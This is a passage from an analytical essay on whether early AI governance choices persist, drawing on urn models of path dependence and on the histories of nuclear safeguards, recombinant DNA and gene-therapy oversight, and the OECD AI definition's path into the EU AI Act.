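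Page adds that the urn's contents depend on how many balls of each color have been drawn, not on the order. Three red draws followed by a blue one leave the same urn as a blue draw followed by three red ones. The first draw matters more than the tenth because it has nine more draws to influence. A late choice can still match the final result as well as an early one does, which makes it hard to work out from the result which choices mattered. Someone who knows only that the tenth ball was red should expect a final red share of 2/3, the same as if they knew only that the first was red, because a red tenth ball suggests that the urn was already mostly red.

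The balancing urn also starts with one red and one blue ball, but each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. If red gets ahead, red draws become more likely, and each of them adds a blue ball, so the share of red returns to one half whichever colour came first. Two histories, one starting with a red draw and the other with a blue one, differ in their share of red by 1/3 after the first draw, as in Pólya's urn. When the urn holds *n* balls, the average difference is 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)), so after ten draws it has fallen to 1/66, while in Pólya's urn it is still 1/3.

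Under Pólya's rule, an urn might hold 9 red and 3 blue balls after some years, giving red a 75% share. If someone then adds 12 blue balls, red's share falls to 9 out of 24, or 37.5%, which is also the new estimate of its final share. The effect of a shock depends on its size relative to the number of balls already in the urn. In an urn with 900 red and 300 blue balls, the same 12 blue balls would reduce red's share only to about 74%.

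Pólya's urn represents a world in which early choices last. The balancing urn represents one in which functional needs decide the outcome, because too much of one kind of institution creates demand for the other. The tipped-in balls represent a critical juncture, a short period when the usual constraints loosen and choices have unusually lasting effects. Pierson expects such periods to punctuate political development.

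Adding balls to the urn is a slightly misleading picture of a crisis. It changes red's share but also makes that share harder to change afterwards, since the color of the next draw makes a difference of 1/25 instead of 1/13. Taking balls out would show constraints loosening. If the urn went from 9 red and 3 blue to 3 red and 1 blue, red would still have 75%, but the next draw would make a difference of 1/5. A real crisis may both remove balls, by discrediting old rules, and add them, by bringing in new demands. If the public arrival of capable chatbots in late 2022 was such a crisis for AI governance, then the choices of 2018–2020 came before it, and their lasting influence depends largely on how many of the old balls were left.

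### Reddel's urn model of openness

Max Reddel (2020) applied Page's urns to AI in *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University. Reddel wanted to reconcile the near-term and long-term camps by studying openness, meaning how much AI researchers and companies disclose. Openness has benefits now because it spreads useful techniques. Drawing on Nick Bostrom's analysis, Reddel argued that it could be dangerous later because it may speed up development and intensify the race between developers, leaving less time to make advanced AI safe.

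The thesis divides openness into 11 aspects, including source code, data, safety techniques, an organisation's goals and the membership of its ethics board. Each aspect has one of five levels, from very low to very high, and the research community moves to a new combination of levels once a year. Reddel assumed that most moves are small, that past years influence the next move (with older years counting less), and that moving towards openness is easier than moving away from it.

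Reddel gave three reasons for the last assumption. Scientists and programmers have a long tradition of sharing. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, many researchers criticised it. And nobody can take back what they have published, because others will have copied it.

Reddel concluded from these assumptions that, given enough time, every aspect would reach the highest level and stay there. In a scenario for 2075, general AI is about to arrive and people want more secrecy, but researchers who grew up with extreme openness cannot change their habits in time. Reddel therefore recommended not making science, source code, data and development tools any more open than they already were, while being as open as possible about safety techniques, organisational goals and ethics boards.

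The model copies an urn that Page calls the biased Pólya process. Page's version starts with one maroon and two brown balls. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour. Drawing brown in period *t* adds 2*t* brown balls, so later brown draws add more. In the long run brown's share approaches 100% whatever happens early on. Drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time. Page built the urn this way to show that both options can have increasing returns and still leave only one possible result, like the petrol car.

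Reddel's urn has the same rules for adding balls but starts with one ball of each colour. The long-run result is the same, but Page's demonstration no longer works, because drawing the weaker colour first leaves two balls of each colour and the weaker colour's share stays at a half. Reddel also counted the possible combinations of levels as 161,051, which is 11 to the power of 5. With 11 aspects and five levels, the number is 5 to the power of 11, or about 49 million, though the argument does not depend on this count.

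More seriously, Reddel calls the process equilibrium dependent but also says that it has a unique equilibrium. Under Page's definitions, both cannot be true. If maximal openness is the only possible long-run result, nothing researchers do in 2020 can prevent it, and advice on how to avoid it makes no sense within the model.

Early choices can delay the process from reaching its equilibrium. In Reddel's urn, let the favoured colour stand for openness. If the first ball drawn is closed instead of open, the open share is 25 percentage points lower after that draw, about 20 points lower on average after the second, and about 15 after the third. If advanced AI arrives soon enough, this delay may be all an early choice needs to shape how it is governed. Reddel acknowledged that the process might be far from equilibrium when superintelligence arrives. But the case for acting early then depends on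 how fast the gap closes, and the thesis has no data on that.

Reddel never wrote out transition probabilities for the openness process, so the claim that it behaves like the biased urn depends on the three reasons for the bias. The point about retraction is weaker than it seems. Teams cannot withdraw code they have already published, so a field's stock of knowledge is hard to shrink. But they can stop publishing new code if their habits or incentives change. Some leading developers did become less open within a few years of the thesis. OpenAI, for example, offered GPT-4 only as a service.

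Reddel's thesis allows that the bias might be tiny or wrong, that it might apply to only some aspects, and that perhaps only recent years count. The last possibility matches another of Page's urns, in which each added ball comes out after a fixed number of draws, so early draws eventually have no influence.

### Doubts about lock-in

*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputes the usual story that typists are stuck with QWERTY although the Dvorak layout, from the 1930s, is much faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the main evidence for Dvorak's superiority, a US Navy study from the 1940s, was badly designed, and that August Dvorak himself had probably been involved in it. A US government test in the 1950s had found no gain that would justify retraining typists. If Dvorak was not much better, the survival of QWERTY is not evidence that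 markets get stuck with bad choices.

In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis separated three cases that people tend to lump together. In the first, an early choice lasts and does no harm. In the second, the choice was sensible given the information available, and people regret it only later. In the third, people could have known at the time that a better option was within reach, but still failed to take it. They regarded only the third case as a real failure, and thought convincing examples were very rare. Part of their reasoning was that if a switch would bring large gains, somebody can usually make money by organising it, for instance by offering discounts to early adopters or lending out machines.

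This reasoning is weaker for public rules than for keyboards, because no one can own and sell a better Security Council the way an entrepreneur can sell a better keyboard. The people who would gain from reforming a public institution are often scattered, and those who would lose may control the procedure for changing it. So harmful lock-in is probably easier to find in politics than in markets, though this does not show that it is common.

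Liebowitz and Margolis's distinctions also bear on the Collingridge dilemma. If the AI governance choices of 2018–2020 turn out to be regrettable, it will often be because nobody at the time knew what frontier models would be like. Liebowitz and Margolis would not count such choices as failures.

Another objection is that institutions rarely stay the same or break suddenly, as the urn with the tipped-in balls might suggest. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, two political scientists, argued in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) that institutions mostly change bit by bit. They distinguished four forms of change:

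- displacement, in which new rules replace old ones;
- layering, in which people add new rules or bodies to the old ones without removing them;
- drift, in which a rule stays the same while circumstances change its effect;
- conversion, in which people use an old rule for a new purpose.

In their account, which of these happens depends on whether the rule's defenders can block reform and how much freedom people have in interpreting it. When defenders can block reform and the rule leaves little room for interpretation, reformers tend to add something alongside it. On the Security Council, for example, governments could not remove the five permanent seats, but in 1965 they increased the number of elected seats from six to ten. Drift is harder to notice because the text does not change. A minimum wage fixed in cash buys less each year when prices rise, so its opponents only have to block increases.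 Conversion can turn a law against people it was never aimed at. Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890 to control business monopolies, but courts later applied it to trade unions.

Gradual change makes persistence much harder to judge. A 2019 principle on human oversight could still appear in a company's policies in 2026 but have drifted into irrelevance if the company's systems now act faster than anyone can supervise. It might also have been converted into something more demanding. Layering is probably the most likely form of gradual change in AI, since governments can write rules for frontier models without touching their older rules on bias or privacy. The old rules would then last, but they may not have influenced the new ones.

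*Revised-Path Dependence* (Bednar, Page and Toole, 2012) models processes in which a later outcome can change an earlier one or its meaning. In the simplest case, each period's outcome replaces a randomly chosen past one, and eventually all the outcomes are identical. A historian who saw only the final record might conclude that the first choice had determined the rest, when later choices had rewritten the record. Something similar can happen when a government or company describes its present policy as what it has always believed.

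Pólya's urn also leaves room for change. In *Breaking the Path of Institutional Development?*, Crouch and Farrell (2002) criticized political scientists for treating path dependence as highly deterministic, although the urn model allows for alternative paths. If an urn holds 9 red and 3 blue balls, the next draw still has a one in four chance of being blue. Crouch and Farrell argued that people can turn to such alternatives when they see a need for change. In AI governance, the alternatives might be a dormant committee, an unused legal power or a few specialists whom nobody has consulted for years.

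Dafoe's doubts are about competition. He wrote his doctoral thesis on whether people control technological change, and now leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he responded to the old saying that technology only opens a door by arguing that military and economic competition "forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. He thinks many claims of path dependence in technology are "probably overstated". As an example of how strongly a system can return to its earlier course, he cited Germany and Japan, whose economies were back on their pre-war paths within a decade of the end of the Second World War.

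He does accept that some choices have momentum. Americans, for example, built spread-out cities around the car and now find it hard to give them dense, walkable centres. He advises looking for places where effort has lasting effects and avoiding those where the system will counteract it equally strongly.

If Dafoe is right, the early AI choices most likely to last are those that create little competitive disadvantage. A shared format for reporting test results might survive for decades because no company gains much by abandoning it, while a promise not to build a certain kind of system would be much less likely to last.

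But competition does not override every costly rule. Since 1962 the United States has required companies to show that a new drug works before they can sell it. Trials are expensive and drug companies compete hard, but the rule binds every company that sells there, so none can get ahead by ignoring it. Dafoe's mechanism is strongest when the rule does not bind some competitors, which is common between countries and less common within one. A binding national law on AI might therefore last longer than a voluntary commitment by a few laboratories, unless foreign competition leads the government to weaken it.

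### Four checks for persistence

The theory allows for early choices that last and for early choices that make no difference, and the two can look alike afterwards. To count an early AI choice as having lasted in the sense the bridging claim needs, one would want to establish four things:

1. The rule or body is still in force, and still does something like its original job.
2. Documents link it to the later decision, for example through a citation, a copied definition or a record of who drafted what.
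3. People had a real alternative when they made the early choice.
4. Later actors would otherwise have chosen differently.

The first check refers to the original job because drift and conversion can change what an institution does even if it survives. The second guards against treating a resemblance between an early choice and a later one as evidence of influence, an easy mistake to make with Pólya's urn in mind. Documents from the time help here, since people revise their accounts of the past. The third matters for steering because if only one option was feasible, nobody could have chosen a better one.

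Most claims of lasting influence will fail the fourth check or be impossible to settle, because that check concerns a history that did not happen. Researchers can compare places that made different early choices, or look for people who wanted something else and could not get it. The balancing urn could pass the first three checks and still fail the fourth, because it returns to one half regardless of the early draws.

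The permanent seats on the Security Council pass all four tests. The seats still exist, and the Charter names their holders. Australia and other smaller countries fought to limit the veto in 1945, so the arrangement was contested from the start. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have campaigned together for permanent seats, which is good evidence that governments designing a council now would choose differently.

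It is less clear whether an early choice explains why American employers still provide health insurance. Historians have traced the practice to wartime wage controls, and national insurance, which President Truman proposed in 1945, was a realistic alternative. But doctors' organisations fought his plan, and they might have defeated it even if no company had ever offered cover. The wage controls may have decided the outcome or only made it happen sooner.

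An early AI principle could easily be in the same position. By 2023, the need for safety testing and human oversight was fairly obvious, so someone drafting rules for frontier models might well have asked for both even if nobody had written them down in 2019. To pass the fourth check, the early text would have to explain something less predictable about the later one, such as an unusual definition, a particular threshold, or the choice of one body over another to do the work.

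## What happened to early rules for nuclear technology and genetic engineering?

Nobody can yet tell whether an AI rule will last for decades, but the early rules for nuclear technology and genetic engineering are at least about fifty years old. People wrote them before knowing how either technology would develop, and the records are good enough to apply the four checks.

### Nuclear inspections

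In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for "effective enforceable safeguards" against the destructive use of atomic energy. Safeguards came to mean the accounts, measurements and inspections that show whether a country is moving nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons.

In March 1946, an American government committee concluded that inspection could not be enough while each country ran its own nuclear industry, and it called for an international authority to own or operate all the dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June, adding that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Fischer writes that Stalin and many other rulers would never have given an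 international body so much power. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's founding Statute and then worked there for more than twenty years.

The Soviet Union wanted governments to destroy all existing bombs before discussing controls. In June 1947 it also proposed that countries report their nuclear activities and admit inspectors. Fischer notes that this closely resembled the system most of the world accepted twenty years later, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans rejected the proposal as inadequate, and the UN commission gave up in 1949 after about 200 sessions.

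This failure had a lasting effect. By 1953, according to Fischer, American policymakers thought it was too late to verify that neither side had a secret stock of bombs or bomb material. In 1946, when only one country had bombs, an inspector could at least have hoped to account for them all. So delay can remove an option, as the bridging claim suggests. But it is hard to see who could have changed the outcome, since Stalin had ordered his own bomb programme within days of the attacks on Japan.

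Countries that exported reactors and fuel then made their own agreements with buyers, who promised to use them peacefully. Some sellers sent inspectors, who in time began to audit the material and take samples for analysis. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, regard these visits as the foundation of the international safeguards system.

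In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers put some of their material into a common pool for peaceful use, under a new international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy as well as control it. The Statute of the IAEA gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for safeguarded material. But the statute applies safeguards only to projects the agency assists and activities governments ask it to inspect. A country could therefore accept inspectors at an imported reactor and legally keep other nuclear material uninspected.

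The International Atomic Energy Agency wrote its first inspection procedures in 1959, for a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. Its first general rules, in 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. The agency adopted broader rules in 1965, then added procedures for plants that reprocess spent fuel or make new fuel. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date the safeguards system to the mid-1960s, which suggests that the agency's founders had settled little in 1957 about how inspections would work.

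### From the Non-Proliferation Treaty to Iraq

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty gives the inspection work to the IAEA and refers to its Statute and safeguards system. The IAEA's role was still unsettled in August 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank. Western European governments already had their own inspectorate, Euratom, and did not want the IAEA to replace it.

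After the treaty came into force in 1970, a committee of nearly fifty countries held 82 meetings to write a model agreement. It kept the agency's older definition of a nuclear facility and its rules for exempting material or releasing it from safeguards. But the older rules covered particular items, so the committee also needed a way to follow material through a country's whole nuclear industry. Under the new method, operators divide their plants into areas and keep accounts of what enters and leaves each one. At each stocktaking, inspectors compare the accounts with the material present, and they use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything in between. The agency aimed to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it set at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

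The model agreement covered far more material than the Statute had required, but its access rules were narrower in practice because it limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points". Its aim also differed, since the Statute rules out any military use of safeguarded material, while the treaty forbids only nuclear explosives. A country may therefore take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine. The 1957 Statute did not prevent governments from changing the scope or purpose of inspections.

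In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium and designing a nuclear weapon. Iraq belonged to the treaty and had accepted inspections. The agency could detect material missing from a declared plant, but it had no procedure for finding a separate programme with no obvious connection to one. It could in principle demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it didn't know where to look.

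The model agreement may not have been to blame. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* calls the conventional view of the agency's legal authority before 1991 an "ill-founded belief". *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, named for the model agreement's document number, likewise treats the governing board's 1992 decisions as a return to the original intent on undeclared material. On this reading, inspectors already had the authority to look for hidden material, but officials and governments made little use of it for twenty years. Carlson and colleagues quote a view from that period that "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" would be unacceptable to everyone. They add that the agency then had no method for spotting a wholly hidden programme, so this restraint had practical as well as political reasons.

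The agency's reform programme of 1993 separated measures the agency could take at once from those that needed new legal authority. It could already analyse more information about each country, demand the designs of new plants earlier, take environmental samples at declared sites and arrive unannounced. It needed governments to agree before it could get wider declarations and access to places beyond the declared plants. They put these powers into an Additional Protocol in 1997, which is a clear case of layering because a country accepts it on top of its existing agreement.

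By May 2020 the protocol was in force in 136 countries, including 54 of the 63 that had nuclear facilities and a comprehensive agreement. The agency says it cannot conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use unless the protocol is in force there. A government planning a secret programme has an obvious reason not to sign, so a voluntary protocol is likely to be missing where inspectors need it most. Governments have also continued to argue over the agency's authority. In 2012 several objected to its practice of planning inspections around a whole country rather than plant by plant, and the dispute lasted two years.

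The IAEA easily passes three of the four checks. It still inspects nuclear material, the treaty cites its Statute, and governments could realistically have left inspections to exporters or set up a separate body for the treaty. The remaining check, whether governments would have chosen differently without the agency, is harder to judge. The Soviet Union had proposed inspecting national programmes in 1947, ten years before the agency opened, and the great powers were unlikely to accept anything stronger. Something like the present system would probably have emerged anyway.

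The agency's existence probably did affect how soon that happened and who did the work. Some member countries at first doubted that international inspection was feasible, but their confidence grew with practical experience in the 1960s, according to Carlson and colleagues. Without the agency, the treaty's negotiators would have had to invent an inspectorate while also trying to agree on everything else.

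The Statute was also easy to build on, because governments could extend inspections without amending it. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the members present and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. But one clause already lets the agency apply safeguards to any of a country's nuclear activities at that country's request, and Mexico used it in 1968 to put its entire programme under inspection before the treaty required anyone to. So the 1957 design lasted largely because others could add most of what mattered later. Those additions took forty years, which is relevant to any proposal for an international AI agency on the same model.

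### From Asilomar to gene therapy

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, and called for strict self-governance until they understood the risks better.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974. In 1976, with the committee's help, the NIH turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines that bound any laboratory taking NIH money. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* reports that other federal agencies adopted the guidelines and private companies took notice of them. As experience with the technique reassured people, the NIH relaxed the guidelines,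 exempted some kinds of experiment and left more of the review to local committees.

These local reviews lasted long enough that some researchers came to see them as a nuisance. Enama, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Update on policy change proposal to end Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) review*, counted more than 100 local reviews in ten years for one NIH centre's HIV vaccines. The NIH also still required the reviews for a vaccine type that researchers had been giving to people for over twenty years. Enama and her colleagues worked in the part of the NIH that ran such trials, so they had an interest in ending the requirement. Still, their complaint suggests that a precaution can outlast the uncertainty that justified it.

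By 1982 the committee was running short of work. A presidential commission on medical ethics suggested that it review proposals to put DNA into patients, and it agreed. The organisers of Asilomar had deliberately kept human genetic modification off their agenda, so the rules on containing microbes gave little guidance on when a doctor might alter a patient's genes. The committee set up a fifteen-member working group that included scientists, ethicists and lawyers, and the group wrote a new document for gene therapy. The committee, its public meetings and researchers' habit of complying with it carried over from the 1970s, but most of the guidance was new.

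That document contains the most striking example of persistence in either history, a short paragraph on germline changes that guided NIH policy for 34 years with small revisions. Germline changes alter reproductive cells and pass to a patient's descendants, unlike changes to blood or bone marrow cells. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) traces the document's wording from draft to draft. LeRoy Walters had belonged to the working group himself, but the account rests mainly on minutes and published notices. Three members drafted the paragraph during a lunch break on 1 April 1985. In its final form, it stated that the committee "will not at present entertain proposals for germ-line alterations".

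The 1985 wording also applied to CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place that dates from 2012 and made it much easier to edit embryos. In April 2015 Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, quoted that wording to explain why the agency would not fund research on editing embryos.

The drafters probably helped the rule last by defining what they would not consider by its result, a deliberate change to the genes people pass on, rather than by technique. Baum's worry about narrow laws going out of date therefore applied less to it. The rule also barely restricted researchers, since nobody in 1985 was ready to do what it ruled out, and the words "at present" gave opponents less reason to fight it. It still had gaps, because the drafters were thinking of the DNA in a cell's nucleus and didn't foresee mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to keep a mother from passing on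 a disease through the small amount of DNA outside the nucleus.

The paragraph passes the check on documents, because Collins quoted it. It almost certainly fails the check on whether later actors would otherwise have chosen differently. Collins gave two other reasons in the same statement. Congress had banned federal spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had authority over any clinical use. The NIH could have refused on those grounds even if the three members had never written the paragraph. Many European countries had also reached a similar position without the committee, through a 1997 convention that bans deliberate changes to the genes of descendants.

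The choice of who would do the reviewing is more likely to have had a lasting influence. Walters and colleagues write that the committee's offer to review gene therapy forestalled a new regulatory agency, which several congressional leaders wanted in the mid-1980s. Britain created a statutory regulator for embryo research and fertility treatment in 1990, and it now decides on mitochondrial replacement case by case. In the United States, Congress has barred the FDA since 2016 from considering any application to make heritable genetic changes. The ban was aimed at embryo editing but also blocks mitochondrial replacement. The United States might have more room for judgement today if it had created an agency in the 1980s, but disputes over abortion and embryos could easily have restricted that agency too.

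### The end of the committee

The committee's authority came from NIH funding. It could refuse to consider a proposal from a researcher with an NIH grant, but its guidelines never became federal regulations, and privately funded researchers could choose whether to submit their work. Outside the United States, the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. A committee whose influence depends on grants would have even less influence over AI companies that raise their money from investors.

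In the mid-1990s the FDA took over deciding whether gene-therapy trials could go ahead, and the committee kept only the public discussion of unusual cases. Finch and Gostin (2026) report in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* that a patient's death in a 1999 trial brought more scrutiny. A later review found that although gene therapy would continue to raise scientific and ethical questions, not every proposal was novel enough to need a public hearing. The NIH narrowed the committee's role accordingly in 2016, and after that only about 1% of proposals needed its attention. Gostin chaired the review, so he is partly describing the results of his own advice.

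In 2019 the NIH ended the reviews and replaced the committee with a panel that advised on emerging biotechnology in general. In May 2025 the panel's members learned that the government was closing it too, and they met for the last time that September. The NIH director promised that public discussion would continue in other ways but did not make clear how.

The laboratory safety rules that began in 1976 are still in force. Researchers with NIH money have to follow them, local committees check that they do, and the NIH revised them in 2024 to deal with gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through a wild population. These rules pass the first two checks easily. Asilomar probably also gave them features that a later regulator would not have reproduced, such as the reliance on local committees, though other countries have biosafety rules without having held a conference. The national forum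 for discussing hard ethical cases lasted 45 years under one name and six more under another.

### The cases in *Bridging the gap*

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas used Asilomar as one of three historical cases to examine whether a research community has more influence on policy when it is united. Their paper, *Bridging the gap*, proposes that the two AI camps cooperate through incompletely theorized agreements.

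Stix and Maas use nanotechnology as their example of division. In 2003 Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of machines that build things molecule by molecule, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in public about whether such machines were possible. Stix and Maas cite scholars who think coverage of the argument turned an uncertain field into two opposed camps. They describe the episode as a missed chance to engage politicians in developing the technology responsibly. By their account, biologists and lawyers at Asilomar agreed on shared standards and discussed them openly, which drew public interest and gave policymakers a better-informed debate.

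The other example of unity is missile defence. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of natural and social scientists came to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems because they thought defences against nuclear missiles could upset deterrence. They agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with officials and Soviet scientists, and persuaded important people in the US government. This helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences.

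These cases give only some support to the idea that unity helps. Many atomic scientists also wanted international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, and they failed, as Stix and Maas acknowledge. By 1972, both superpowers had their own reasons to avoid an expensive race in missile defences, so the scientists may have been arguing for something the governments were already inclined to accept. Communities also agree more easily on narrow questions. The organisers of Asilomar left out human genetic modification and biological weapons, and if they had included them, the meeting might have been more like the quarrel over nanotechnology.

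The three cases show influence at the time, not whether early rules last. Stix and Maas argue separately that AI policy will become more rigid as framings and interests settle, and that early gains could bring lasting benefits. A community that persuades one generation of officials can still fail to persuade the next. The missile treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

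### Choosing cases because they lasted

People looking for historical lessons start with arrangements they have heard of, which are mostly those that survived or failed spectacularly. Suppose that governments and scientists made 100 early attempts to regulate new technologies, and that 10 were still working thirty years later. If historians wrote about nine of the survivors and six of the rest, a reader would find that nine of the fifteen cases, or 60%, had lasted, when the true rate is 10%. Reading more of the same histories would not correct the error, because nobody wrote about the missing cases.

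Carefully chosen examples can also support almost any lesson about institutions. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at trade, climate, ozone, labour and other regimes and found advantages and disadvantages to both centralised and fragmented governance. The World Trade Organization made common trade rules very powerful. Cihon had earlier used the Montreal Protocol to show that a weak agreement can lead to a strong one, but the protocol also encouraged replacing ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to agree to phase them down. Cihon and colleagues concluded that locking in a bad structure might be worse than having many separate bodies. Their cases show that both good and bad choices can last, but not which is more common.

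A single well-documented case can refute a sweeping claim. The 1985 paragraph is a counterexample to the claim that no rule written before a technology matures can apply to it decades later. That the rule applied doesn't prove that it changed the outcome, because Collins also gave two other reasons. Cases can also reveal mechanisms to look for elsewhere, such as the open clause in the IAEA's Statute. Whether that mechanism would work for AI depends on details we can't learn from history. Nuclear inspectors could build a system around material that they can weigh, and nobody has shown that AI has an equally good thing to measure.

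To find out how often early choices last, one has to list them first and then see what became of each. The IAEA's Statute makes this possible on a small scale. Eisenhower's main idea was a pool of nuclear material, and the drafters gave it a long article that even covered protecting the stores from bad weather. Fischer writes that by 1958 it had become politically impracticable for the agency to start on some of its main tasks. The pool never became what Eisenhower had described, although in 2019 the agency opened a modest reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supplies fail. Inspection, which the drafters had limited to assisted projects and volunteers, became what the agency is known for. Someone tracing the present agency back to its origins would notice the article on safeguards but could easily miss the one on the pool.

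The same precaution applies to AI. A researcher will learn more by starting with the principles and standards of 2018–2020, including the forgotten ones, and following each of them forward than by starting with the laws on frontier models and searching the earlier documents for similar wording. People wrote so many sets of principles in those years that she would almost certainly find some.

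## Did early AI principles and standards shape the rules for frontier models?

Enough documents exist to trace what became of three early texts: the definition of an AI system that the OECD adopted in 2019, the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission that year, and the drafts of the ISO and IEC committee that Cihon urged researchers to join. The most detailed binding rules for frontier models are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Some wording or ideas from each text reached the Act or the standards around it.

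The caution about choosing cases that lasted applies to these texts because they are famous. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) report in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the OECD's policy observatory had recorded more than 700 national AI policy initiatives by 2021, and most of them never became widely known. If the three famous texts had only a small effect on frontier rules, the lesser-known initiatives probably had less.

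### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compare policies and agree on recommendations. On 22 May 2019 its members adopted AI Principles, which ask governments and developers to make AI transparent, safe and accountable. The principles have no legal force. Members also had to agree on a definition of what the principles covered, and that definition has spread more widely than the principles themselves.

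The 2019 definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", for objectives set by humans. It mentions neither intelligence nor any particular technique. A month earlier, the European expert group had defined AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour". Tallberg and colleagues note that critics thought this definition was both too broad and too narrow in the technologies it covered.

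In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act. The proposal's definition of AI kept the OECD's phrase about human-defined objectives but covered only software built with certain listed techniques, which ranged from machine learning to ordinary statistics. The Council, where national governments negotiate, shortened the list in December 2022. The European Parliament dropped the list in June 2023 and used the OECD's text as its basis, as the blog post *OECD new definition of artificial intelligence systems* (2023) reported. The OECD's members then revised their definition on 8 November 2023, four weeks before the final round of negotiations on the Act.

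| | OECD, 2019 | Commission, 2021 | Council, Dec 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | OECD, Nov 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to listed techniques | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Objectives | human-defined | human-defined | given | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit |
| System "infers" | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Content" among the outputs | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
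| Environments | real or virtual | those it interacts with | those it interacts with | physical or virtual | physical or virtual | physical or virtual |
| May adapt after deployment | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

In a post about the revision, the OECD used ChatGPT to explain why objectives can be implicit. ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating text that people have written and partly from their feedback on its answers, rather than having them programmed directly. The word "content" made clear that the definition included systems that generate text or images.

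The table also shows that influence ran both ways. Every change the OECD made in 2023, except the one about adapting after deployment, had already appeared in an EU draft. Karathanasis (2023) compared the new OECD text with Parliament's and found them still closely aligned, except for the words "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness". The OECD may have borrowed from the EU drafts, or the same experts may have advised both. In its post, the OECD gave alignment with rule-making in the EU and Japan as a reason for the update, and presented this as a way to reinforce its "foundational position" in AI governance.

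The OECD's definition of an AI system nearly matches the EU's, partly because the OECD changed its own while the EU was still legislating. Since the OECD adopted its recommendation in 2019, someone reading it today could easily conclude that the EU copied the 2019 text. Bednar, Page and Toole modelled this kind of rewritten record.

Even so, the definition does well on the four checks for persistence. It is still in use and still determines what the rules apply to, although some of those rules now carry fines. In *Recital 12*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, legislators explicitly say they wanted the definition closely aligned with the work of international organisations, for legal certainty and international convergence. People also had real alternatives in 2019, including the expert group's definition. There is also unusually good evidence of what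 later actors would otherwise have chosen, because the Commission had already written a different definition and the legislators gave it up.

But the definition has little bearing on frontier models. The Act's duties for them apply to any "general-purpose AI model", which legislators defined separately, by how general the model is and how wide a range of tasks it can perform competently. The preamble also explains that a model is not an AI system on its own. California's 2025 law on frontier models does define an AI model in nearly the OECD's 2023 words, but it uses the computing power used in training to determine which models it covers. Any definition seriously proposed after 2019 would have included large language models. The OECD's wording probably mattered for simple statistical software, which the Commission's list might have caught and the final Act mostly leaves out.

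### From ethics guidelines to a product-safety law

In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from companies, universities and campaigning organisations. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, after revising a draft in response to more than 500 submissions. It set out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
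- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

The early principles were voluntary. In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper that proposed binding rules for high-risk uses of AI, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The proposal of 21 April 2021 turned these into articles of a draft law. In its impact assessment, the Commission traced the preparatory work for that proposal back to the expert group, so the group's link to the law is as well documented as the OECD's.

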